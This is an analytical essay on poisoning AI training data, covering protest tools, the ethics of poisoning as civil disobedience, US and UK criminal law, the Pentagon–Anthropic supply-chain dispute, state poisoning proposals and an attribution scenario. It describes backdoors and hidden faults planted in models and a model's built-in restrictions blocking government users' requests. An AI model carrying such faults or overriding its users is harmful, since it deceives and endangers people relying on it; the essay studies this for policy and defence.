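The US defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, and lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks the framework must cover. This could eventually turn some of the agencies' suggestions into contract terms. The EU's AI Act covers data poisoning in its requirements for high-risk systems, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

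### What companies disclose

AI companies publish system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks, when they release models. These can describe the training data in very general terms. For example, the 2025 card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models lists public web text and data from other companies among the sources, and mentions deduplication and classification as cleaning methods. A buyer can't tell from this description how much planted text would get through.

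Companies have some reason to be vague. Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools also make them available to attackers. But a company could give the Pentagon its test results in private.

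## Protest, self-protection and sabotage in ethics and law

The word "poisoning" covers acts that differ in whom they deceive and whom they could hurt. An artist who runs a drawing through Glaze and a saboteur who plants a backdoor meant for an army's AI system both interfere with training data, but the reasons for excusing the artist mostly don't apply to the saboteur.

### Four acts that people call poisoning

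*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) examines the influence the public has over technology companies because they depend on its data. It describes three ways to use that influence: people can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), contribute data meant to harm a company's technology (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

Withholding data is the easiest tactic to defend because it deceives nobody. Website owners do it when they block AI crawlers. Withdrawing data is harder because a trained model may already have learned from it, but in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Many people might join a data strike, in which users withhold or delete their data. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were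 interested in stopping or changing their use of a company's technology as a protest, and 30% were already doing so. But a small strike barely affects a system trained on a large part of the web.

Altering one's own work is similar in some ways to withholding it. Vincent and colleagues class altered images as poisoning, but point out that when a company detects and deletes poisoned data, the result is the same as a data strike. That outcome would satisfy an artist who uses Glaze to prevent imitation. Nightshade is a mixed case, because an undetected image altered with it can also distort what the model learned from other people's work.

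Publishing falsehoods to make a model worse is more troubling. Vincent and colleagues call poisoning "inherently deceptive" and note that it affects a system's other users. Someone who lies on a dating site may protect their own privacy but makes the site worse for everyone looking for a partner. The harm could be greater if the poisoned system supports medical decisions or helps disabled people.

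A hidden fault meant for one user fits badly into the data leverage framework, which relies on pressure. A backdoor that nobody has noticed puts no pressure on anyone. Protesters could announce the backdoor and make demands, but the developer would then know to look for it.

Opponents of military AI could instead give their data to a developer that refuses military work. This alternative, called conscious data contribution, harms nobody directly. One advantage is that extra data helps a small system far more than a large one. However, it would not stop an army from using its present supplier, and the favoured developer might later accept a military contract.

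### The case for poisoning as civil disobedience

Three researchers at Monash University, writing in Stuff, argue that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience. Their argument needs roughly four premises:

1. AI companies, with the state's approval, do people serious injustice.
2. Lawful objections have not stopped them.
3. People may sometimes break the law to oppose a serious injustice.
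4. Poisoning training data is an acceptable way to do so.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. People who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. Rawls thought it was normally justified only against a clear and serious injustice, and after ordinary political appeals had failed. He also asked for restraint where many groups have an equally good case, because the system might not withstand them all acting at once.

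The first premise is disputable when the target is military AI. *Stuff* focuses on rights to privacy, copyright, safe work and education, among others. Opponents of military AI are more concerned about wrongful killing and mass surveillance, which are at least as serious. But other citizens disagree about whether these systems cause such wrongs or help to prevent them, and Rawls wanted the injustice to be plain, as when people are denied the vote. He discussed opposition to unjust wars mainly as conscientious refusal, in which a person declines to take part. A blogger who blocks crawlers because of a company's military contract is closer to this than a poisoner is.

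As for the second premise, lawful protest has sometimes worked, as when Google's employees got the company to drop Project Maven. But outsiders have less influence than employees, and Rawls did not expect people to keep making appeals that were plainly useless.

Rawls's request for restraint matters more for poisoning than for most kinds of protest. If opponents of military AI are entitled to corrupt a shared model, so are opponents of abortion, vaccines or immigration, and the general damage from each group would add up in a model they all use.

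Few people would reject the third premise outright, since most admire at least some past lawbreakers. Most of the dispute is about the fourth.

### Whether disobedience can be secret

Rawls compared civil disobedience to public speech and said people should carry it out openly, with fair notice. Poisoning can't be completely open and still work. If protesters signed and listed their poisoned pages, a developer would leave those pages out of the training data, and the campaign would turn into a data strike.

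Poison Fountain is public about its aims, but its anonymous organisers have not offered to accept the legal consequences. Nightshade's developers come closer to Rawls's standard for civil disobedience, because they published their method under their own names and explained how companies could avoid the harm.

Later philosophers have relaxed these requirements. Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that people can act covertly at first and take responsibility afterwards, and that they need not seek punishment. For Brownlee, civil disobedience has to communicate a sincere condemnation of a law or policy. A poisoner who later explained the act might satisfy this account, but corrupted text does not communicate condemnation if nobody connects it with a protest.

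In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that "uncivil" disobedience can also be justified, including secret, anonymous or destructive acts. This is probably the better defence of poisoning, because it does not require poisoning to resemble a sit-in. But Delmas still expects resisters to respect other people's basic interests and to choose the least harmful means that could work, so the defence depends on whom the poisoning hurts.

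### Bystanders and proportionality

Most kinds of poisoning would probably hurt civilians at least as much as they hurt an army. Rawls regarded acts likely to injure other people as incompatible with civil disobedience, so a campaign that risked corrupting hospital software would fail his test even if nobody involved used a weapon. *Stuff* acknowledges that people trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model may mislead its users instead of putting them off, adding to the harms that the protest was meant to resist.

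A single false web page has almost no chance of harming anybody, as defenders of poisoning can point out, but it also has almost no chance of helping. Participants who hope that thousands of pages together will change a model therefore have to count the harm that thousands of pages could do.

Proportionality is hardest to satisfy when the poisoning succeeds against the military. A targeting system that misidentifies objects still fires, and it may fire at the wrong people. Someone who opposes military AI because its errors kill civilians would then have caused such an error. A fault that made an AI office assistant useless for travel forms would be much easier to excuse, but it would do little to prevent a war.

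### Data taken without consent

The best reply from defenders of data poisoning is that AI companies copied people's work without asking, so they have little reason to complain if some of it harms their models. A person has no general duty to make a website useful to a company that takes its contents without permission.

This defence is persuasive when people alter their own work. It is less persuasive when someone writes a new falsehood for a crawler to collect, because the company has not taken anything the writer wanted to keep. It doesn't apply at all to posting false comments on another person's website, whose owner may have welcomed honest visitors and now has to remove the comments.

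Being wronged does not justify every response. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a trespasser broke into an empty farmhouse to steal old bottles and was shot by a gun that the owners had rigged to a door. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of damages to him. The owners were entitled to protect the house, but not in a way likely to maim someone. An image altered only to keep a model from learning an artist's style is more like the dye that banks hide among banknotes, which spoils the money for the thief. A hidden fault in an agent that can delete files is more like the gun, and it usually harms a customer rather than the company that took the data.

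### What computer-misuse law requires

Rawls, as quoted in Stuff, considered civil disobedience "by definition" illegal, so if poisoning is legal, it would instead be lawful protest, however objectionable. Stuff calls the legal position of individual poisoners unclear and says that criminal penalties may apply under US or UK law. It cites no case of anyone being prosecuted for poisoning a model, so the statutes and rulings on other conduct have to serve as a guide.

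The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Vincent and colleagues also say might apply. Several of its offences require someone to access a computer without authorisation. A blogger doesn't do this, because the developer's crawler comes to the blog. Stuff says that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service, but a blogger who has never used the company's products has not agreed to them. Breaking a website's terms has also been a weak basis for an access offence since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In that case, the Supreme Court cleared a police officer who had searched a database for an improper purpose, on the grounds that he was entitled to use it.

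Another offence in the same Act fits better. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that a web page transmits information to the crawler and that poisoning a model impairs its integrity. A call to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", like Poison Fountain's, would help prove intent.

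The defence would answer that the developer requested the page and chose to train on it, and that the developer's computers then worked as designed. The prosecutor would also have to show that this defendant's page changed the model, which is close to impossible when it was one among billions. But attempt and conspiracy are also crimes, and neither requires proof that the plan worked. The maximum sentence for intentional damage rises to ten years in certain cases, including when the damage affects a computer used by or for the government in national defence.

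A statement is not a crime merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A prosecutor would therefore have a weak case against someone who posted a joke about a rabid vice president on their own website. The case would be much stronger against someone who wrote text that is meaningless to human readers in order to give a model a hidden fault, because such text has little value as speech and an obvious technical purpose.

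UK law may reach further. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised and intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about the impairment is also enough. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so the offence could cover a campaign that publishes poisoned text for any developer to collect.

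A court would still have to decide whether publishing a page is an act in relation to the developer's computer, and whether a company that collects pages automatically has consented to whatever they contain. *DPP v Lennon* (2006) suggests that such consent has limits. A teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The first judge dismissed the case because email servers exist to receive email, but the High Court held that the owner's implied consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a company running a crawler does not consent to collecting pages published to sabotage its model. However, Lennon sent his messages directly to a server he had chosen, while a blogger only publishes a page that a crawler may find.

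Section 3ZA of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to national security or human welfare, or create a significant risk of it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the damage is to national security or could kill people. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended such damage or was reckless about it.

### Sabotage of defence material

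The US sabotage statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2155, makes it a crime to injure, destroy, contaminate or infect "national-defense material" with intent to obstruct the national defence. The prosecutor need not prove that the defendant accessed a computer or lacked authorisation. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies. The material covered includes articles of any description that are intended or suitable for use in national defence, along with their parts and ingredients. Congress was thinking of things like fuel and ammunition, so a court would have to decide whether a model's weights or training data qualify.

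Most existing campaigns would be hard to prosecute under this law, mainly because it requires intent to obstruct the national defence. Someone who wants all AI to get worse, or who enjoys fooling chatbots, does not have that intent. A campaign aimed at military AI would have declared it in its appeal for volunteers. Naming a particular injustice makes a protest look more like civil disobedience, but it also gives prosecutors evidence of sabotage.

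Courts have set some limits on what counts as sabotage. In 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences of a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, painted slogans and splashed blood on a building that stored enriched uranium. A jury convicted them of sabotage under § 2155. In *United States v. Walli* (2015), an appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions but not those for damaging government property. It reasoned that the activists had not meant to impair the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, and that their actions were not practically certain to do so. Protesters who corrupted training text mainly to make a point could rely on this ruling. The ruling would help them less if they had designed a fault to make a military AI agent fail.

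### What counts as a supply-chain risk

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has since raised the question of how broadly "sabotage" can be read. The Pentagon was concerned that Anthropic, as the supplier, might do the poisoning itself, and nobody accused outsiders of it.

The statute at the centre of the dispute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows the Defense Secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system, secretly give it harmful functions or otherwise undermine it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. Congress passed the law in 2010, when it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code from a globalised technology industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Before using the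 power, the Secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in late 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then issued two formal designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief on appeal that one rests on § 3252 and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of a 2018 law on buying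 technology. In its preliminary ruling that March, the Northern District of California (2026) wrote that no domestic company had ever received the § 3252 designation.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that its model was a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government at first suggested that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. It later dropped this claim and argued that the company might secretly corrupt a new version before delivering it, which government lawyers called "model poisoning". The America First Policy Institute argued in a brief supporting the government that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does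 not intend sabotage.

Anthropic replied that it had stated its terms openly and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version with prompts that imitate real work.

### Two courts, two readings

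Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the § 3252 designation on 27 August 2026. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, not an open disagreement about a contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process.

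The Pentagon's technical worry was reasonable, since tests can miss a well-made backdoor, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Google. The government's other positions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of poisoning. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, government lawyers said that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, though they added that the Pentagon could forbid this separately.

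Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided two to one on 25 September, upheld Claude's exclusion under § 4713. That statute refers to "any person" where § 3252 has "an adversary", and adds "otherwise manipulate". The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also pointed out that a dispute about an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

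The judges disagreed mainly about motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, manipulating a product can simply mean controlling it skilfully. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception.

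Because the statutes are worded differently, both results could stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

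Poisoning by outsiders fits these definitions more easily than a contract dispute does. A protester who secretly planted a fault in a military model would be acting deceptively and with hostile intent, which would satisfy even Judge Henderson's narrower reading. The phrase "any person" also includes people with no connection to the supplier. Under the majority's reading, the protester's reasons would not matter. But both statutes regulate what the government buys and don't provide for fining or imprisoning a protester, so the penalty for the poisoning would fall on the company that sold the model.

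## How poisoning and the responses to it could escalate

A company that loses a military contract because someone poisoned its model has good reason to respond, perhaps by refusing to train on text from strangers or by asking prosecutors to act. The conflict escalates when each side's defensive step gives the other a reason to go further. This can happen even if the poisoning doesn't work, because people also respond to threats they only believe are real.

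### Two ways a conflict can grow

In *War and Misperception* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasts two mistakes that can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each relies on threats to protect itself, and those threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight, sometimes because their earlier compromises looked like weakness. Conciliation helps in a spiral and firmness helps against an aggressor, but choosing the wrong one can make either conflict worse.

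The right choice depends mainly on what the other side wants. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's work, concessions are safer when the other side has no larger aims than those it declares, its claims are legitimate, it is weak enough that nobody mistakes a concession for surrender, and the concession doesn't give it the means to take more. These conditions are only a rough guide. According to Good Authority's *Good to know spiral and deterrence in international conflicts*, research offers little guidance on when each pattern will dominate.

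By these tests, a dispute with artists who use Glaze could become a spiral. The artists want companies to ask for their consent or pay them, and receiving a licence fee would not put them in a stronger position to demand more. If a company removed the protection and trained on their pictures anyway, they would have a reason to want stronger tools. Poison Fountain fits the deterrence model better, because its organisers object to machine intelligence itself and an AI company could satisfy them only by closing. Opponents of a particular military contract fall between the two. Their demand is limited, but a company might fear that cancelling one contract would invite campaigns against its other contracts.

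Both models assume governments that can decide to stop, but nobody can promise to stop on behalf of a loose group of volunteers. Jervis also warns that growing hostility does not prove that a misunderstanding caused it. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats before Pearl Harbor, but he thinks these mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible. An army that wants AI and a pacifist who wants it to have none also have incompatible goals.

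### Which steps have already happened

| Actor | Step | Status | Possible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | Publishing corrupted text for crawlers | Observed | Developers trust strangers' text less |
| Protesters | Planting a fault meant for a military system | Only argued | Prosecution for sabotage |
| Site owners | Blocking or trapping crawlers | Observed, mainly in response to scraping | Some crawlers evade the blocks |
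| AI companies | Using licensed or synthetic data | Observed, for several reasons | Protesters look for other kinds of pressure |
| Governments | Excluding a supplier as a security risk | Observed, in a contract dispute | The supplier sues |
| Governments | Security rules for military AI that cover poisoning | Planned in the United States | Suppliers limit what data they accept |
| Governments | Prosecuting people who poison models | Only argued | Some protesters stop and others become more secretive |
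| Rival states | Poisoning each other's military AI | Only argued, with no confirmed public case | Retaliation in kind |

There is no public example of the whole sequence, in which protesters poison a military model, a government punishes them, and they respond with something worse. Some of the steps have been observed, but most of those had causes other than poisoning.

### Crawlers, blocks and a smaller open web

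Website owners and the companies that run AI crawlers have come closest to this kind of escalation. Owners complained that crawlers ignored their instructions, and some set traps for them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A month later it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers to get past such blocks, and it added new blocks in response. Perplexity disputed this, saying that it was fetching pages for users who had asked about them. Each company could therefore say it was serving its own customers. But the dispute was about access and payment, and had little to do with poisoning or military contracts.

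The blocks are already shrinking the supply of open text. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by Longpre and colleagues, found that within about a year, owners had blocked AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the most important sources in C4, a widely used training set, although these restrictions covered only about 5% of all the text in C4.

When careful publishers block AI crawlers, propagandists and protesters gain influence over the training data that remains, as government-controlled media already have. A site owner who blocks crawlers in self-defence can therefore give developers another reason to stop using data from the open web.

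Developers who do so can license text or have a model write it. Licensing may calm the dispute with artists and writers, since payment is one of the things they want. Discarding an altered picture also gives the artist no new grievance. Model-written text is a less complete solution, because a model that has learned a false claim can repeat it.

If developers stopped using the open web, protesters would also lose a lawful form of pressure, the data strike, because withholding their data would no longer affect developers. A few might then try to recruit employees or contractors who have access to the licensed data, though that is speculation.

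Much of the harm would fall on people outside the dispute. Universities and small developers rely on free archives such as Common Crawl because they can't afford large licences. Readers would also lose access if website owners put their pages behind logins to keep crawlers out.

### Protesters, prosecutors and suppliers

The insider who told The Register that "what's left is weapons" was describing poisoned text, but the same reasoning could lead someone to harsher methods. A person who believes that AI threatens humanity may not give up if lawful objections have failed and posting corrupted code fails too. Participants with much weaker commitments, such as a member of r/poisonai who is there for the jokes, will probably lose interest long before considering sabotage.

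A government that treated everyone who poisons training data alike could create the opponents it feared. Charging an artist with sabotage for altering her own drawings would support the claim that artists can't protect their work lawfully. Ignoring someone who had planted a fault in an agent that can delete files could encourage others to do the same. Jervis recommends policies that won't fail disastrously if their assumptions about the other side are wrong. For a developer, that could mean quietly filtering out strangers' jokes and reporting only hidden faults that could injure someone.

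The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involved no poisoning, but it escalated faster than any protest. Within months, a disagreement over contract terms led to two security designations and two lawsuits. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers, but that does not show that their models do the work as well as Anthropic's.

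An army needs its suppliers to report when their training data may have been poisoned, but a company that has watched the government exclude a competitor might hesitate to report a suspicious pattern. If it stayed silent, other suppliers using the same web pages would get no warning.

### Poisoning as a weapon of states

Governments could also start poisoning data themselves. Bresnick and Probasco argued in November 2026 that the growth of AI analysis creates an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy. An army that bases its decisions on large amounts of data gives its enemies a reason to tamper with that data. Bresnick and Probasco also warned of potentially profound consequences for civilian uses of data. Hospitals, banks and researchers use some of the same public sources as armies, so poisoning meant for a military target could harm them too, or make them lose confidence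 in data that nobody has tampered with.

In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity for West Point's Lieber Institute, recommended that the United States poison rivals' training data. American law allows covert action to influence military conditions abroad if the president makes a formal finding and the government notifies Congress. Conti argues that this authority could cover such poisoning in peacetime. The operation would cost little, while the rival would have to spend heavily to find the damage. Even a rival that found nothing might stop trusting its AI and return to slower human decisions.

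Conti, who advocates poisoning, expects countries such as China and Russia to check their data carefully. Conti therefore considers a recruited insider, who would have access that protesters don't, the most effective way to deliver the poison, though also the riskiest.

The most obvious objection to American poisoning of rivals' training data is that they could respond in kind, and Conti accepts much of this objection. The United States is particularly exposed because its military systems use open, commercial and foreign data. Conti concludes that the country should develop both defences and poisoning capabilities. But a rival that discovered the American programme could use the same argument to start or expand its own.

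Jervis discusses a similar Cold War argument by Richard Perle, a US defence official, who said the United States should build up its arms if Soviet intentions were uncertain. It would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they weren't. This overlooks that the build-up could frighten a country that had no plans to attack. Covert poisoning is harder to explain as self-defence than building tanks, because the government doing it has already interfered with the other side's forces.

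Civilian harm is a more serious problem than Conti's safeguards suggest. The law of armed conflict doesn't formally apply to most peacetime operations, but Conti wants planners to follow its principles anyway. They would target only military systems, using faults designed to appear only in military situations. Experiments with backdoors give little reason to trust that faults would stay within such precise limits. Conti also lists misfires among the errors that would weaken a rival's forces. A weapon that misfires can kill civilians, which the proportionality principle is supposed to prevent. Conti acknowledges that the rival might then blame the United States.

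According to *Scenario 12*, a legal exercise from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, even wartime operations that don't count as "attacks" may be directed only at military objectives. It notes that this rule can be difficult to apply to infrastructure with both military and civilian uses. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* gives a hypothetical in which Ukrainian officials consider whether to delete data on a Russian company's server. Some of the data feeds Russian weapons, but the operation would probably delete civilian data too. Those officials at least know which server they would affect, whereas a state that poisoned a public dataset could not know who would later train on it.

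A state that poisons others' models also weakens any norm against doing so. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms under which states should protect technology supply chains and try to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. Planting a backdoor in a model is hard to reconcile with those norms. Conti admits poisoning could erode global trust in AI but thinks protecting American troops justifies it. Other governments, and protesters who believe they are saving lives, can justify poisoning in the same way.

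Conti says the United States could gain an advantage through poisoning "without direct confrontation or overt escalation". This is plausible only while the poisoning stays secret. Hershkovitz points out that poison can lie dormant until a crisis or a particular situation activates it. A government that found such a fault during a crisis would have to decide whether it was a precaution planted years earlier or a sign of an imminent attack.

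### A run of wrong answers

Suppose that during an international crisis, an army's AI assistant repeatedly gives the wrong capacity for a port that the army needs. A planner notices the error after a dozen answers. News of the mistakes leaks, and an anonymous group opposed to military AI claims responsibility online.

A failure in a military AI system has at least four possible explanations. The model may have made the kind of mistake it has always made, or the supplier may have changed something for its own reasons. Protesters may have poisoned the training data, or a foreign state may have done so while posing as protesters.

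| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Earlier versions make similar mistakes, and the answer varies with the wording | Every answer repeats the same unusual claim |
| Supplier's change | The errors start with an update, and reversing the change stops them | An unchanged older version gives the same answers |
| Protest | The false claim is in the training data and comes from pages with a clear link to a campaign | The pages went up after the data was collected |
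| State posing as protesters | The same pages have links to a known state operation | Identifiable people with a long record of protest created them |

Investigators can begin with simple checks. They can rule out retrieval manipulation by asking again with web search turned off, and they can put the same questions to an older version of the model and to the civilian product. They should also check the army's own documents, since a clerk may have entered the wrong figure. If the assistant is repeating that figure, none of the four explanations is needed.

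Timing can mislead them. A supplier's change usually takes effect with an update, but poison from pretraining also arrives with a new model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators initially put the chance of ordinary error at 90%, a supplier's change at 9% and poisoning of any kind at 1%. They then learn that the errors began with a new version. They think this had a 10% chance of happening by coincidence if the cause was ordinary error, and a 90% chance under either of the other explanations. Multiplying gives

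ordinary error: 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.090

supplier's change: 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081

poisoning: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

Dividing by the total of 0.18 gives probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. If the group's claim of responsibility is five times as likely when poisoning is the cause as when it is not, the probability of poisoning rises from 5% to about 21%. The investigators would still have to divide that 21% between protesters and a foreign state.

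To get much further, investigators would need the training data, which is held by the supplier, one of the suspects. Even if they found the false claim in the data, they would still have to compare models trained with and without the suspect pages, as with Poison Fountain, and doing this with full-size models is expensive. Hershkovitz lists model forensics and attribution among the main gaps in current research.

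Even a perfect analysis of the model would not distinguish protesters from a state posing as them, because the same text has the same effect whoever publishes it. Investigators would need evidence about people, such as who registered and paid for the websites, and whether intelligence agencies had seen officials discussing the operation. A claim of responsibility is weak evidence. In 2015 a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate said it had taken the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air on behalf of Islamic State, but investigators later linked the attack to Russian hackers. Protesters also have a reason to claim successes they had nothing to do with.

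Wrongly accusing protesters could lead to arrests and discourage lawful criticism, while the real fault stayed in the model. Wrongly accusing the supplier could deprive the army of a useful tool during a crisis. Wrongly accusing a foreign state could do far more harm. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had helped them.

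Such mistakes may become easier to make, according to a Special Operations leader's warning reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026). Jervis also finds that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, officials usually think they misread its motives, when they may have misread the situation it faced. Officials who already worry about a rival may similarly see a hostile plan in a series of ordinary errors.

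Wrongly dismissing a real attack is also risky, because the fault could appear again when it matters more. But the army can protect itself before it knows who is responsible. It can stop using the assistant for port planning, check the figure with people at the port, review plans that relied on it and save a copy of the model for investigators. Hershkovitz recommends wargames that test how analysts and commanders behave when AI output is plausible but unreliable. The port case would make a good exercise, particularly if the organisers sometimes made the cause an ordinary error instead of an attack.

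### What limits escalation

Poisoning has not visibly hurt any army so far, so governments have little to retaliate for. Weak results also make it hard to keep volunteers interested. Membership of r/poisonai barely grew even after the rabies story, its greatest success. Failure could push a few committed people towards harsher methods, but most followers of an online joke would find it easier to stop posting.

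Many defences are cheap and don't hurt the people they are meant to stop. A protester whose page a developer discards will probably never find out. Escalation between states often involves a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Discarding a web page or limiting what an agent can delete is plainly defensive and doesn't threaten a rival state. A secret government programme to study poisoning is more ambiguous, because knowing how to detect an attack may help someone carry one out.

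The slow pace of pretraining also helps limit escalation. Months can pass between a page's publication and the release of a model trained on it, so neither side has to respond within minutes, as it might in a missile crisis. Developers have time to investigate and protesters have time to change their minds, although protesters can't take back text that a crawler has already copied. If a dormant fault were discovered during a war, both sides would have much less time.

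Several of the actors have a reason for restraint because poisoning could harm them too. Many protesters rely on the same models as everyone else, or have relatives treated in hospitals that rely on them. States that corrupt a public dataset may also damage their own companies' models, since developers in many countries train on overlapping parts of the web. The risk of harming themselves deters actors from attacking public data much more than from attacking a closed military dataset, and it has little effect on someone who wants all AI to fail.

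Lawful channels can get people part of what they want, as they did for protesting staff at Google and Microsoft. Artists can also seek licences. Such concessions are fairly safe by the conditions in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, because the people asking are weak and their demands are limited. A company can describe a concession as its own policy if it doesn't want to appear to reward threats.

However, Jervis observes that people notice dramatic threats more than cooperation, which can look like nothing is happening. A licensing deal that satisfies thousands of illustrators may get less coverage than one anonymous call to attack AI. Companies that want fewer people to turn to poisoning would do well to publicise cases in which an open objection changed their policy.

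Courts can also contain a dispute by giving the losing side a legal way to challenge the decision. Anthropic sued over its exclusion and continued to argue its case in public. This may encourage other critics to do the same, depending partly on how the appeals end. If a company can lose government work for openly refusing a contract term, an employee with similar objections may decide that it is safer to say nothing and act in secret.
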